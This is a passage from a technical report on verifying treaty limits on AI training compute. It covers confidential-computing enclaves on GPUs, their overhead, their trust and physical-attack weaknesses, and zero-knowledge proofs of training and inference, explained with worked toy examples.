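Even a complete set of valid reports can leave out some of the work done on a chip. Gloria Z points out that each report covers one virtual machine, and the operator could run a different, unmonitored model in a second one on the same hardware. The two are isolated, so the first cannot detect the second. Detecting it would require counting everything the chip does, perhaps with the performance counters that processors already contain. But the CounterSEVeillance attack has shown that detailed counters can also expose secrets.

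### Where the time goes

Accelerators do arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. Passing data or instructions between chips is slower, because the sender has to encrypt them and the receiver has to decrypt them.

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from confidential mode on a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell model, changing only that mode between runs. Both work at a company called Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sent a piece of work to an accelerator, raising the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. When a model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) answered eight requests at once, each step involved about 185 such pieces. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, and the system produced a third less text. In a synthetic test that bundled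 a whole step into one piece of work, the slowdown was only 4%.

Much of the penalty on a single accelerator therefore comes from software that wasn't designed for confidential mode. Serving software often copies each new token (a word or part of one) back to the CPU while the accelerator starts on the next. In confidential mode, the accelerator had to wait for the copy to finish, until a patch moved the copying to a separate thread.

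The table shows the share of normal throughput lost during inference, meaning running a finished model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but calculates them relative to the slower speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. The oldest figures, from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), are converted in the same way.

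| Test | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, May 2025 | one H100 | several models, swapped in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | one H100 | models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | one B200 | 8 billion parameters, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | one B200 | 72 billion parameters, patched software | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
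| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | eight B200s | 229 billion parameters, patched software | about 3% |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300 server | 397 billion parameters, patched software | 1–7.5% |

Performance was poor in the swapping test because every new model had to cross the encrypted link from the CPU. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, that link carried 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so a 100-gigabyte model would take 29 seconds to load instead of two. In another of their tests, the link reached about 10 gigabytes per second. A model that stays on the accelerator has to load only once. The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With eight B200s, it was 14% for 256-token answers and between 1% and 5%, depending on the run, for 2,048-token answers, because the accelerators exchange most of their data while reading the question.

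The figures most relevant to a limit on training are less favourable. On eight B200s, a dense model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds for work that normally took 13.95, or 13% longer. A model of about 43 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, took 11% longer. When the dense model used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, the slowdown rose to 24%. The lower precision speeds up the calculations but not the exchange of results between accelerators, so encryption slows a larger share of the job. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between accelerators, so better software would not help much.

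At 13% overhead, a 100-day run on 10,000 chips would take 113 days unless the state added roughly 1,300 accelerators. The real overhead at that scale is probably higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers and left out the time needed to start and attest the enclaves.

Re-running only a sample of the work inside enclaves would take far less computation. The example run used a million chip-days, where a chip-day is one accelerator working for a day. Suppose its log has 300,000 blocks and the verifying state picks 300, enough for a 95% chance of catching a state that had falsified 1% of them. Re-running those blocks would take 1,000 chip-days, or about 16 days on one 72-accelerator rack with the 13% penalty. The original training could run at full speed outside any enclave if the re-run reproduces its results closely enough to compare.

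### What is already in use

Enclaves already protect private AI services for consumers. Gloria Z describes designs in production from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the company Tinfoil that follow a common pattern. Before sending any data, the user's device requests an attestation, checks it, and then opens an encrypted channel into the enclave. The attestation is only useful if the company also publishes its software, or at least a log of the versions it uses. An outside auditor could request the same attestations without seeing any user's data, so these services provide a working model for the inspector's side of a treaty check. NVIDIA says its accelerators will help Apple expand its service, Private Cloud Compute.

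The one outside audit that Gloria Z discusses, a review of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, concentrated on start-up settings that the measurement missed. These services also guard against milder opponents, such as a provider that might cut corners or a dishonest employee. Nobody designed them for a state inspecting a rival that may hold the machines and influence their manufacturers.

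*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 research prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, comes closer to a treaty check. It ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside an enclave to keep both the developer's weights and the auditor's test data secret. Gloria Z notes that research on enclave verification has so far used small models in CPU enclaves and still needs testing on frontier models. AICert, a tool from the French company Mithril Security that records how a model was trained, was still unfinished in August 2025, when RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned against using it in production.

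In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A developer sends a customer encrypted weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the customer's hardware has attested that it meets the agreed conditions. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The standard would do little to bind an inspected state, which already has its own weights unencrypted. Nor does it record what a model is used for after the key is released.

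NVIDIA also offers a version of its confidential mode for developers that rent whole servers without virtual machines. The developer runs and verifies the environment itself and keeps the company that owns the building out of it. This version too assures the model's owner, whereas a treaty would have to assure a rival government. NVIDIA cautions that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

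Baker and colleagues think that functions built into AI chips could eventually check a state's claims with smaller margins of error than any other layer they consider. Researchers would first need ways to establish what a chip actually ran, even when the operator has disguised the code, and to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Manufacturers would then have to build openly vetted security features into their leading products, and states might have to replace insecure chips they had already installed.

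## Can an enclave be believed when the inspected state owns the machine?

An enclave check on the declared run produces a short signed report. The signature proves that a key certified by the manufacturer signed the words "within the limit", but not that a sealed program on a real chip produced them. To believe that, the verifying state must trust the chip, the company that made it and the state that owns it. The inspected state must trust the same chip with its secrets.

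### What each side has to believe

The verifying state has to believe four things:

- The chip is genuine, so its circuits do what the manufacturer says they do.
- Nobody has a copy of the chip's signing key.
- Nobody has used the vendor root key to certify a key that belongs to no real chip.
- The inspected state has not tampered with the chip.

An inspector has little more than the manufacturer's word that a chip's private key exists only inside that chip. Nertney (2023) writes in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the company burns a private key into each chip's fuses, keeps the matching public key and destroys every copy of the private one during manufacture. Nobody outside the factory can confirm the destruction, because a surviving copy would produce equally valid signatures. Someone who controls the vendor's root key doesn't need a copy, since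 they can generate a new key and certify it as belonging to a chip that was never made. Gloria Z considers this dependence on a few certifying companies the hardest part of the technology to accept.

The inspected state has to believe that the chip has no hidden channel to its maker's government. If it keeps the machine off every network, only the signed report leaves the room, which limits what a compromised chip could send. Even if every byte of a 2,355-byte report carried stolen data, sending a 100-gigabyte model would take about 42 million reports. A single report could still leak a small secret, such as the exact number of operations in the example run, which would fit into eleven bytes. Working offline also has a drawback for the verifying state. NVIDIA normally checks accelerators through an online service, and Nertney warns that a local check may rely on out-of-date information about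 which certificates the company has withdrawn.

If every chip comes from a company in state A, state B bears both of these risks and A bears neither. When A inspects B, B has to fear that the chip leaks B's data. When B inspects A, B has to fear that A's government has obtained the root key and forged the verdict.

Neither state can settle the matter by reading the design, because manufacturers keep much of it secret. Nertney explains that NVIDIA began encrypting its accelerators' firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for weaknesses, but this also stops inspectors from searching it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the system together from scattered disclosures. Only one component, the kernel module that drives the accelerator, was open source, and the paper relies on guesses about how some of the others worked. When Google reviewed version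 1.5 of Intel's TDX, its reviewers did not have the source code of one component.

### Whom the manufacturers designed against

Customers who rent machines worry about a dishonest administrator or a remote attacker who has taken over the operating system. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential containers (sealed packages of software), for example, focuses on threats from the host operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the cloud provider. A cloud company's locked cages and cameras deal with most of the physical risk.

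Under a treaty, the inspected state owns the cages and cameras around the machine. It has state laboratories and can keep the machine for months. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the state can also practise an attack in secret on copies of the equipment until the attack works reliably.

The manufacturers say they do not protect against such an owner. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel likewise says its memory encryption does not protect against attacks by someone with direct access to the hardware. NVIDIA promises slightly more. Nertney lists "basic" physical attacks on the H100 as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. But the H100's confidential mode depends on an enclave in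 the CPU, so a state that can defeat that enclave may not need to attack the accelerator.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these exclusions matter. In August 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted two of the keys that SGX depends on. Intel (2024) replied that the people involved had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and recommended settings. Under a treaty, the inspected state would decide whether to install those fixes.

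Two university teams later published physical attacks on SGX. Intel acknowledged that both could expose protected data, including the keys that sign attestations, but did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said a setting on newer processors gives additional protection against one of them. Researchers then extended the other attack to those newer processors, and Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), left its position unchanged. The same research also exposed data in use under AMD's SEV-SNP, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* also mentions NVIDIA's confidential mode among the products that whole industries rely on.

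The most recent case is AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, which describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD again called the attack outside its threat model, but this time it had already released fixes for the affected products.

AMD also excludes side channels, which are clues that leak from a working chip, such as its pattern of memory use. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques in one recent paper as known, documented and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code that leaks less information.

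Intel tells anyone relying on an enclave that they "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Enclaves can still suit cloud customers such as banks, which can choose a provider with good physical security, but a verifying state would have to rely on the physical security of the state it is checking.

### Why a stolen key is worse than a broken machine

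Many of these attacks expose secrets inside the enclave without directly changing the program's result. The inspected state already knows what is in its own training log, but the chip's signing key is also a secret, and a state that can read the key can sign any result it likes.

Suppose the 200-day run in the example used 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the limit. With a stolen key, the inspected state could skip the check and write the report on an ordinary laptop. It would fill in the measurement of the agreed program, the published Merkle root and the verifying state's latest random number, add "within the limit" and sign. The report would pass every step of the verifying state's examination, and closer examination would not help, because the forgery would have exactly the same form as a true report.

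A fault in one machine does less damage than a stolen key, because it affects only the checks that run on that machine, and inspectors might find signs of tampering if they opened it. A stolen key works anywhere, for every later check, and the original chip can go on working normally while someone else uses its identity. The manufacturer can withdraw a compromised chip's certificate, but only if it learns of the theft. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* reported a similar problem with an older version of AMD's technology. AMD had dismissed the flaw because it required physical access, but Robert Buhren, who discovered it, said an attacker needed access only once and could then exploit it remotely.

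The danger is greatest if the verifying state accepts reports from any genuine chip of the right model. The inspected state could then buy a chip anywhere, take as long as it needs to extract the key, and use that key for every check. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping a list of the public keys of every machine at an agreed site and rejecting reports signed by any other key. This would also exclude a newly certified fake, whose key would not be on the list. Intel notes that owners can already show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

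The verifying state could also choose machines at random. Suppose a store holds 500 registered machines and the inspected state has extracted keys from five of them. If the verifying state picks one machine for each check, the inspected state can forge the verdict 1% of the time. If it picks three and requires all of them to agree, the chance that all three are compromised is 5/500 × 4/499 × 3/498, or about one in two million. This assumes that the inspected state obtained each key separately. If it had a copy of the manufacturer's records, or a method that worked remotely on every machine, random selection would not help.

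### Guards, seals and cameras

The most direct remedy is to end the inspected state's sole control of the machine. If both states guard it, conditions are closer to those the manufacturers designed their enclaves for, where attackers can send data to the machine but cannot open it.

Cankaya considers physical security necessary for any near-term system. Inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and would examine randomly chosen parts. To keep the guards from spying, the inspected state could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Cankaya accepts tamper-evident seals as an extra layer but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee, without guards, that a highly capable opponent has not tampered with a device.

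Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt for data centres, which usually have cameras already. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but expect that doing so on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide.

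That argument depends on the kind of check. If all 10,000 accelerators must report their own activity, a state that wants to hide a large violation has to tamper with thousands of them. If the verdict comes from re-running a sample on one rack, the state may have to tamper with only that rack. A sampled audit therefore needs much stricter guarding, although guarding one room is much cheaper.

### Several makers, open designs and keys that nobody installs

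Using chips from several makers would reduce the verifying state's dependence on any one of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inspected state can forge reports from a given maker's chips. If a valid verdict needs signatures from two makers' chips, the chance of forgery falls to 1%, provided the weaknesses are independent. But both chips must read the secret log, so if each has a 10% chance of containing a hidden channel, the inspected state's risk of a leak rises from 10% to 19%. It can offset this by controlling what leaves the room.

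The makers also have to be independent of one another's governments. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so combining their chips would not reassure a state that suspects the US government of influencing all three.

Another approach is to derive the key from the chip itself, using a physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF measures the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves between chips and computes a key from them whenever the chip needs it. The factory never installs a key, so it has no list of keys to leak or hand over. Gloria Z thinks PUFs may be the only way to avoid trusting the manufacturer about where the keys came from. Someone still has to record which public key belongs to which genuine chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key has to be in ordinary circuits while the chip uses it, and a well-equipped attacker might read it there. They suggest deriving the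 key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the chip's enclosure, so that opening the enclosure would destroy the key.

Open designs address the fear that a chip does something its maker has not disclosed. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Engineers from both states could study every circuit in such a design. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. She expects more to follow because components that rivals share tend to become public, as encryption methods and operating system kernels have.

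The published design covers only a small part of the processor, and it does not show what the factory made. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Cankaya doubts that scans can be conclusive. Researchers have shown that a chip can be secretly altered during fabrication by changing its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The altered chip has the same gates and layout as an unaltered one, so the change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

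### Hardware built for treaties

Petrie and Aarne propose checking equipment designed specifically for parties that distrust each other. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor monitors the data going in and out, checks whether the work follows an agreed rule and signs the result. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and reveals or responds to tampering.

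Because the guarantee processor does much less than an accelerator, it can be small, slow and open to inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should ideally be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which requires about half a percent of the chip's power. Three of these processors from different manufacturers could run the same check and vote, so that no single processor decides the result. Each party that monitors production could publish its own list of keys, and outsiders could check that the lists match, so that no one has to depend on one vendor's list.

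The enclosure could erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip when it detects tampering. A state might fear that a rival could use this feature to shut down its data centres. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the tamper response physically separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The enclosure is hard to build because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip without letting in tools. An enclosure around the racks would be easier to build, but staff would have to open it whenever something inside failed. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. No one had publicly broken those devices, but Petrie and Aarne think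 states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

The hardware would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the features to all leading designs. After a new generation goes on sale, the older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, chips without the features would drop out of frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

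Retrofitting existing servers could be faster. A guarantee processor could replace the network card, which carries data to other servers, and an enclosure could go around the server. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment so that data centres being built this decade could include flexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

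### Will the market fix the problem?

Gloria Z is optimistic because companies that sell private AI services need enclaves their customers can trust, which gives them a financial reason to fund better hardware and more open software. Years of attacks and repairs would remove the easiest weaknesses, and AI systems that are good at finding flaws could speed this up. On this view, most past breaks are ordinary signs of an immature technology. AMD's decision to fix a flaw outside its stated threat model gives this view some support.

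But commercial customers pay mainly for protection against the opponents they face. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little by defending against a state, and says the root of trust still has no settled solution.

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build a processor that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya cites the failed search for a trusted information barrier in nuclear arms control, quoting a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Even if known flaws were repaired, the verifying state would still have to trust that no unknown ones remained. Cankaya would instead have each state use its own computers to check the other's results.

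The sceptical case is weaker when the chip is one safeguard among several than when both states must trust it completely. A small, jointly guarded site could use enclaves already on sale, with registered chips that the verifying state selects at random. To cheat, a state would then have to both steal keys and get past the guards, and discovery of either effort could expose it. Petrie and Aarne consider existing enclaves probably insecure against a sophisticated state with unrestricted physical access. They still think these enclaves could serve in international agreements while better hardware is developed, especially alongside tamper evidence, national intelligence and independent sensors.

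## How can a proof check a computation without revealing it?

Unlike an enclave's report, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip that produced it. The inspected state can compute the proof on any machine, with no guards present, and the verifying state checks it on its own computer.

### What the proof guarantees

Each proof concerns a statement with a public part, which both states know, and a private input, which only the inspected state knows. For the declared run, the public part is the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the Merkle root of the training log, and the private input is the log. The statement is that the inspected state knows a log with this root whose operations total at most 10<sup>26</sup>.

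A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifying state accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifying state accepts with only a tiny probability, called the soundness error, whatever the inspected state does. Zero knowledge means that the verifying state learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this with a simulator, a program that lacks the private input but can produce conversations that the verifying state cannot tell from real ones. The verifying state could run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing else about the log from the real conversation.

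In the standard textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) reserves the word "proof" for protocols that are sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. He calls the others "arguments" because a cheater with enough computing power could break them. Most practical systems are arguments, but people usually call both kinds zero-knowledge proofs.

The word "knows" in the statement is essential. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the example of SHA-256, which has fewer possible outputs than there are 257-bit inputs. Two of those inputs must therefore share a hash, and anyone can prove this without finding such a pair. Similarly, some log with the published root and a total under the limit almost certainly exists, even if the real log is over it. A treaty therefore needs a proof of knowledge,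 which shows that the inspected state has such a log.

### Turning a program into equations

The inspected state first translates the check into a circuit, a set of equations that hold only if it did every step correctly. The equations use a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to one less than a prime. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime, as in the toy hash earlier in this report, which used 97. Subtraction and division also work. With 97, −5 becomes 92, and dividing by 3 means multiplying by 65, because 3 × 65 = 195 leaves a remainder of 1. Nothing needs rounding, so both sides always get the same result.

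Suppose a log has four entries, 9, 14, 12 and 3, and their total must not exceed 40. Three equations add up the entries, giving running totals of 23, 35 and 38. To show that 38 is within the limit, the inspected state writes the difference, 2, as six binary digits. For each digit *b*, the circuit contains the equation *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. If the total were 45, the difference would be −5, which equals 92 in arithmetic modulo 97. Six binary digits can represent at most 63, so the state could not write 92 in the required form.

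Every entry needs the same test, because otherwise the state could insert a false entry of 92, which would lower the total by 5. The prime must also be larger than any possible total, because a total that reaches the prime starts again from 0. Real systems often use a prime of about 77 digits, while a total of 10<sup>26</sup> has only 27 digits.

Writing such equations by hand for every new check is slow. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, instead uses one set of equations that describes a simple processor. The circuit repeats them for every step of a program, and further equations check that each value read from memory is the one last written there. The inspected state could run the same counting program that the two states wrote for the enclave. The proof would show that the program with this hash, run on a log with this root, returned "within the limit". But each instruction becomes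 many equations, and Thaler found that circuits designed to handle arbitrary programs were still very large.

### Catching a false step with a random number

The inspected state could now convince its rival by showing every value in the circuit, but these include the log. It commits to the values instead, and the verifying state tests them with random numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 how much a single random number can reveal. His check applies to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose the inspected state claims that A times B equals C:

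```
A = 2  3      B = 5  7      C = 28  38
    4  1          6  8          26  36
```

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28. To check all four entries at once, the verifying state picks a random number, say 10, and multiplies each matrix by the column (1, 10), working modulo 97:

1. C times the column gives 28 + 380 = 408 and 26 + 360 = 386, which leave remainders of 20 and 95.
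2. B times the column gives 5 + 70 = 75 and 6 + 80 = 86.
3. A times that result gives 2 × 75 + 3 × 86 = 408 and 4 × 75 + 86 = 386, so again 20 and 95.

The two results match, and the verifying state never multiplied A by B. If the inspected state had written 37 instead of 36, the first step would have given 8 instead of 95. Thaler shows that for matrices with *n* rows and columns, a false product passes with a probability of at most (*n* − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the prime, so the bound here is 1 in 97. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to compute the product the ordinary way.

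As in the warhead protocols, the inspected state must fix its answer before it learns the random number. If it had known the number would be 10, it could have replaced the bottom row of C with 16 and 37, since 16 + 370 is also 386.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the verifying state to read all three matrices, which may contain the model's weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, removes that requirement. It lets one side prove the sum of a very long list while the other side looks at a single value derived from the list.

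The toy log can serve as the list. The inspected state labels the four entries with pairs of binary digits, so that 9 is at (0,0), 14 at (0,1), 12 at (1,0) and 3 at (1,1). Only one formula without squares or higher powers gives these values at those points:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 9 + 3*x* + 5*y* − 14*xy*

The formula also has values at other points, such as (2, 3). Changing even one log entry changes the formula's value at almost every point. The inspected state commits to *f* with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the formula's value at any point. A Merkle root would let it open only entries in the log.

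It then claims that the entries add up to 38, and the two states remove one variable per round.

| Round | Inspected state sends | Verifying state checks | Random challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 − 8*x* | 23 + 15 = 38 | *x* = 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 − 23*y* | 15 − 8 = 7 | *y* = 3 | −54, or 43 modulo 97 |

The expression in the first round is *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). Setting *x* to 0 and then to 1 gives the totals for the two halves of the log. At the end, the verifying state asks for the value of *f* at (2, 3) and accepts because the commitment opens to 43.

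Suppose the inspected state had claimed a total of 33. In round 1 it would have to send a false expression, such as 18 − 3*x*, whose values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 (18 and 15) add up to 33. The true and false expressions agree at only one of the 97 possible values of *x*. At *x* = 2 the false one gives 12 instead of 7, so the state would have to defend another false number in the next round. Eventually it would need the commitment to open to a wrong value, which it cannot do. Its chance of escaping detection through a lucky random challenge is at most 1 in 97 per round. A log with a billion entries needs 30 rounds, and with a 77-digit prime the total chance of escaping is far below 2<sup>−128</sup>, a common target.

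Matrix products fit the same protocol because each entry of the product is a sum. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving that a developer fine-tuned a model correctly, uses sumcheck to check them. For a product C = AB, the verifying state picks a random point in C, and sumcheck reduces the claim about that point to a claim about one point in A and one point in B. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, this takes 12 rounds.

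The version in the table is not yet private, because it reveals 23 and 15, the totals of the two halves of the log. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides such values by adding a random polynomial in each round. It also mixes randomness into the commitments, so that the verifying state cannot test guesses about the weights. A treaty proof would also keep the total of 38 hidden in a commitment, and use the binary digits to show only that it is at most 40.

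### Lookup tables

Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to express as sums and products. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs exponentials. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) notes that these functions often require the most computation if designers write them out as ordinary equations. Designers usually publish a table of inputs and outputs instead, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

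Suppose the table lists ReLU for inputs from −2 to 2, and the inspected state used the pairs (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1). A random number, say 10, merges each pair into one number by adding ten times the output to the input. This gives 11, −2 and 11. The five rows of the table become −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. The state commits to how often it used each row. The verifying state then picks a second random number, say 5, and the inspected state shows that two sums agree:

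1/(5 + 11) + 1/(5 − 2) + 1/(5 + 11) = 1/(5 − 2) + 2/(5 + 11)

The left side has a term for every use and the right side has one for every row used. If the state had claimed that ReLU turns 1 into 0, the left side would contain the term 1/6, which matches no row. Since both sides are sums, sumcheck can verify them.

Tables grow quickly with input length, since a 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows and a 32-bit input needs more than four billion. Designers therefore split large inputs into shorter pieces. One method covered in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Smaller tables mean coarser rounding. *NanoZK* (2026) lists a loss of up to 0.5% in predictive accuracy for zkLLM, an earlier system with 8-bit tables, and reports a far smaller loss for its own 16-bit tables.

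Liang and colleagues convert the model's weights to integers before proving anything, and because of this rounding, the proof applies to an approximation of the model. A treaty would also need a way to show that the integer copy came from the weights the state had declared.

### Replacing the live challenger with a hash

In the proof described above, the verifying state has to send random numbers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 that the prover could compute them instead, by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the toy example, the inspected state would hash the limit, the commitment, the claimed total and the expression 23 − 8*x*, and use the result as the challenge value of *x*. It cannot tailor the expression to the challenge, because changing the expression changes the hash. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check at any time.

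But the inspected state can try many false expressions in private until one produces a challenge it happens to pass. With a prime of 97, this would take about a hundred attempts. If each attempt had a 2<sup>−128</sup> chance of success, a state making a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years. With a live challenger, the state gets only one attempt before its rival sees it fail. Two governments already in contact could therefore keep the live exchange and accept a larger soundness error.

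### Families of proofs

Proof systems differ mainly in the kind of commitment they use. Pairing-based proofs use elliptic curves with an operation, called a pairing, that lets the verifier check products of hidden numbers. Hash-based proofs use Merkle trees. zkLLMPoT uses elliptic curves without pairings.

Designated-verifier proofs use secrets that the two sides set up in advance through oblivious transfer. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver chooses one to receive, without the sender learning which. By repeating and extending this exchange, the states can attach a tag to every committed value. The verifying state holds a secret key, say 13, and a separate number for each value, say 20. If the inspected state commits to 7, it receives the tag 20 + 13 × 7 = 111, or 14 modulo 97. To change the value to 8, it would need the tag 27, which it cannot work out without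 the key. The verifying state never sees the 7 or its tag.

| Family | Proof size | Checking time | Can a third party check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | from a few hundred bytes | milliseconds | yes |
| Hash-based | about 18 kilobytes for a small task, 100 kilobytes or more for large ones | milliseconds | yes |
| Elliptic curves without pairings (zkLLMPoT) | 17–20 megabytes | under half a second | yes |
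| Designated-verifier | grows with the computation | the verifier takes part throughout | no |

The smallest figure is from *Distributed Security* (2026), and the range for large hash-based proofs is from Thaler. *zk-DEAP* (2026) compared two of the families on one small task. Its pairing-based proof was 1,472 bytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check, while its hash-based proof averaged 18,342 bytes and took about 1 millisecond. Either would be fast enough for a treaty, so the choice is more likely to depend on other differences. Many pairing-based proofs need a setup ceremony that creates a secret someone must destroy, and a large quantum computer could forge the proofs.

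If the two states dispute a result, it matters whether outsiders can check the proof. In a designated-verifier proof, the key holder can compute a valid tag for any number, so a record of the exchange convinces nobody else. A verifying state could claim that its rival had failed the check, and the rival could not show otherwise. With the other families of proof, the inspected state could publish the proof for every government to check.

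### What a proof can say about a model

A proof of inference shows that a particular output came from committed weights. This would let a customer confirm that a company had used the model it advertised. The proof does not show how the company trained the model.

A proof of training covers the steps that produced the weights. For each step, it shows that the state ran the model on a batch of the committed data, worked out how each weight should change and updated the weights correctly. The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next. Kaizen, one such system, takes minutes to prove each step for an image model with about 10 million parameters.

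Liang and colleagues avoid this cost with zkLLMPoT by proving how well the finished model performs. With the inspected state as trainer and the verifying state as auditor, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifying state chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable scores. The inspected state translates the model's architecture and the measure into a circuit.
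2. The inspected state commits to the weights.
3. The verifying state chooses the test texts and sends them over.
4. The inspected state runs the model on them and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. Working backwards from the last layer, it uses sumcheck and lookups to reduce each claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input and another about its weights.
6. The verifying state checks each reduction and confirms that the input claimed for one layer is the output claimed for the layer before.
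7. It checks the remaining claims against the commitments and the test texts. It also rebuilds the lookup tables itself, because a state that could supply its own table could change the functions the model uses.
8. It accepts if every check passes and the score is within the range.

The inspected state makes its commitment before it sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a test text of 512 tokens, the proof combines 1,926 separate arguments. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false score passing at roughly 2<sup>−127</sup>, under standard assumptions. They have not yet demonstrated a complete proof for a real model. They timed the main operations on artificial numbers and added up the times.

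zkLLMPoT assumes that a cheating developer wants to exaggerate its model's abilities. Under a treaty that capped abilities, a cheating state would want to understate them. It could commit to a deliberately weakened copy, which would score poorly on any questions, and keep the real model elsewhere. The protocol cannot detect this.

It could also leak information. The verifying state learns the exact score, and an unusually good score on a particular text suggests that it was in the training data. Liang and colleagues present this as a useful feature for auditors, but a rival government could use it to test whether the model had seen a certain military document. The states would have to restrict the questions and the number of tests, and could change the last step so that the proof shows only that the score is within the range.

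### Which proof answers the question about the declared run?

Checking treaty compliance means establishing whether the run that produced a model's weights, from particular data and code, stayed within 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A proof of inference cannot establish this, and neither can zkLLMPoT, because a model's score does not show how many operations went into training it.

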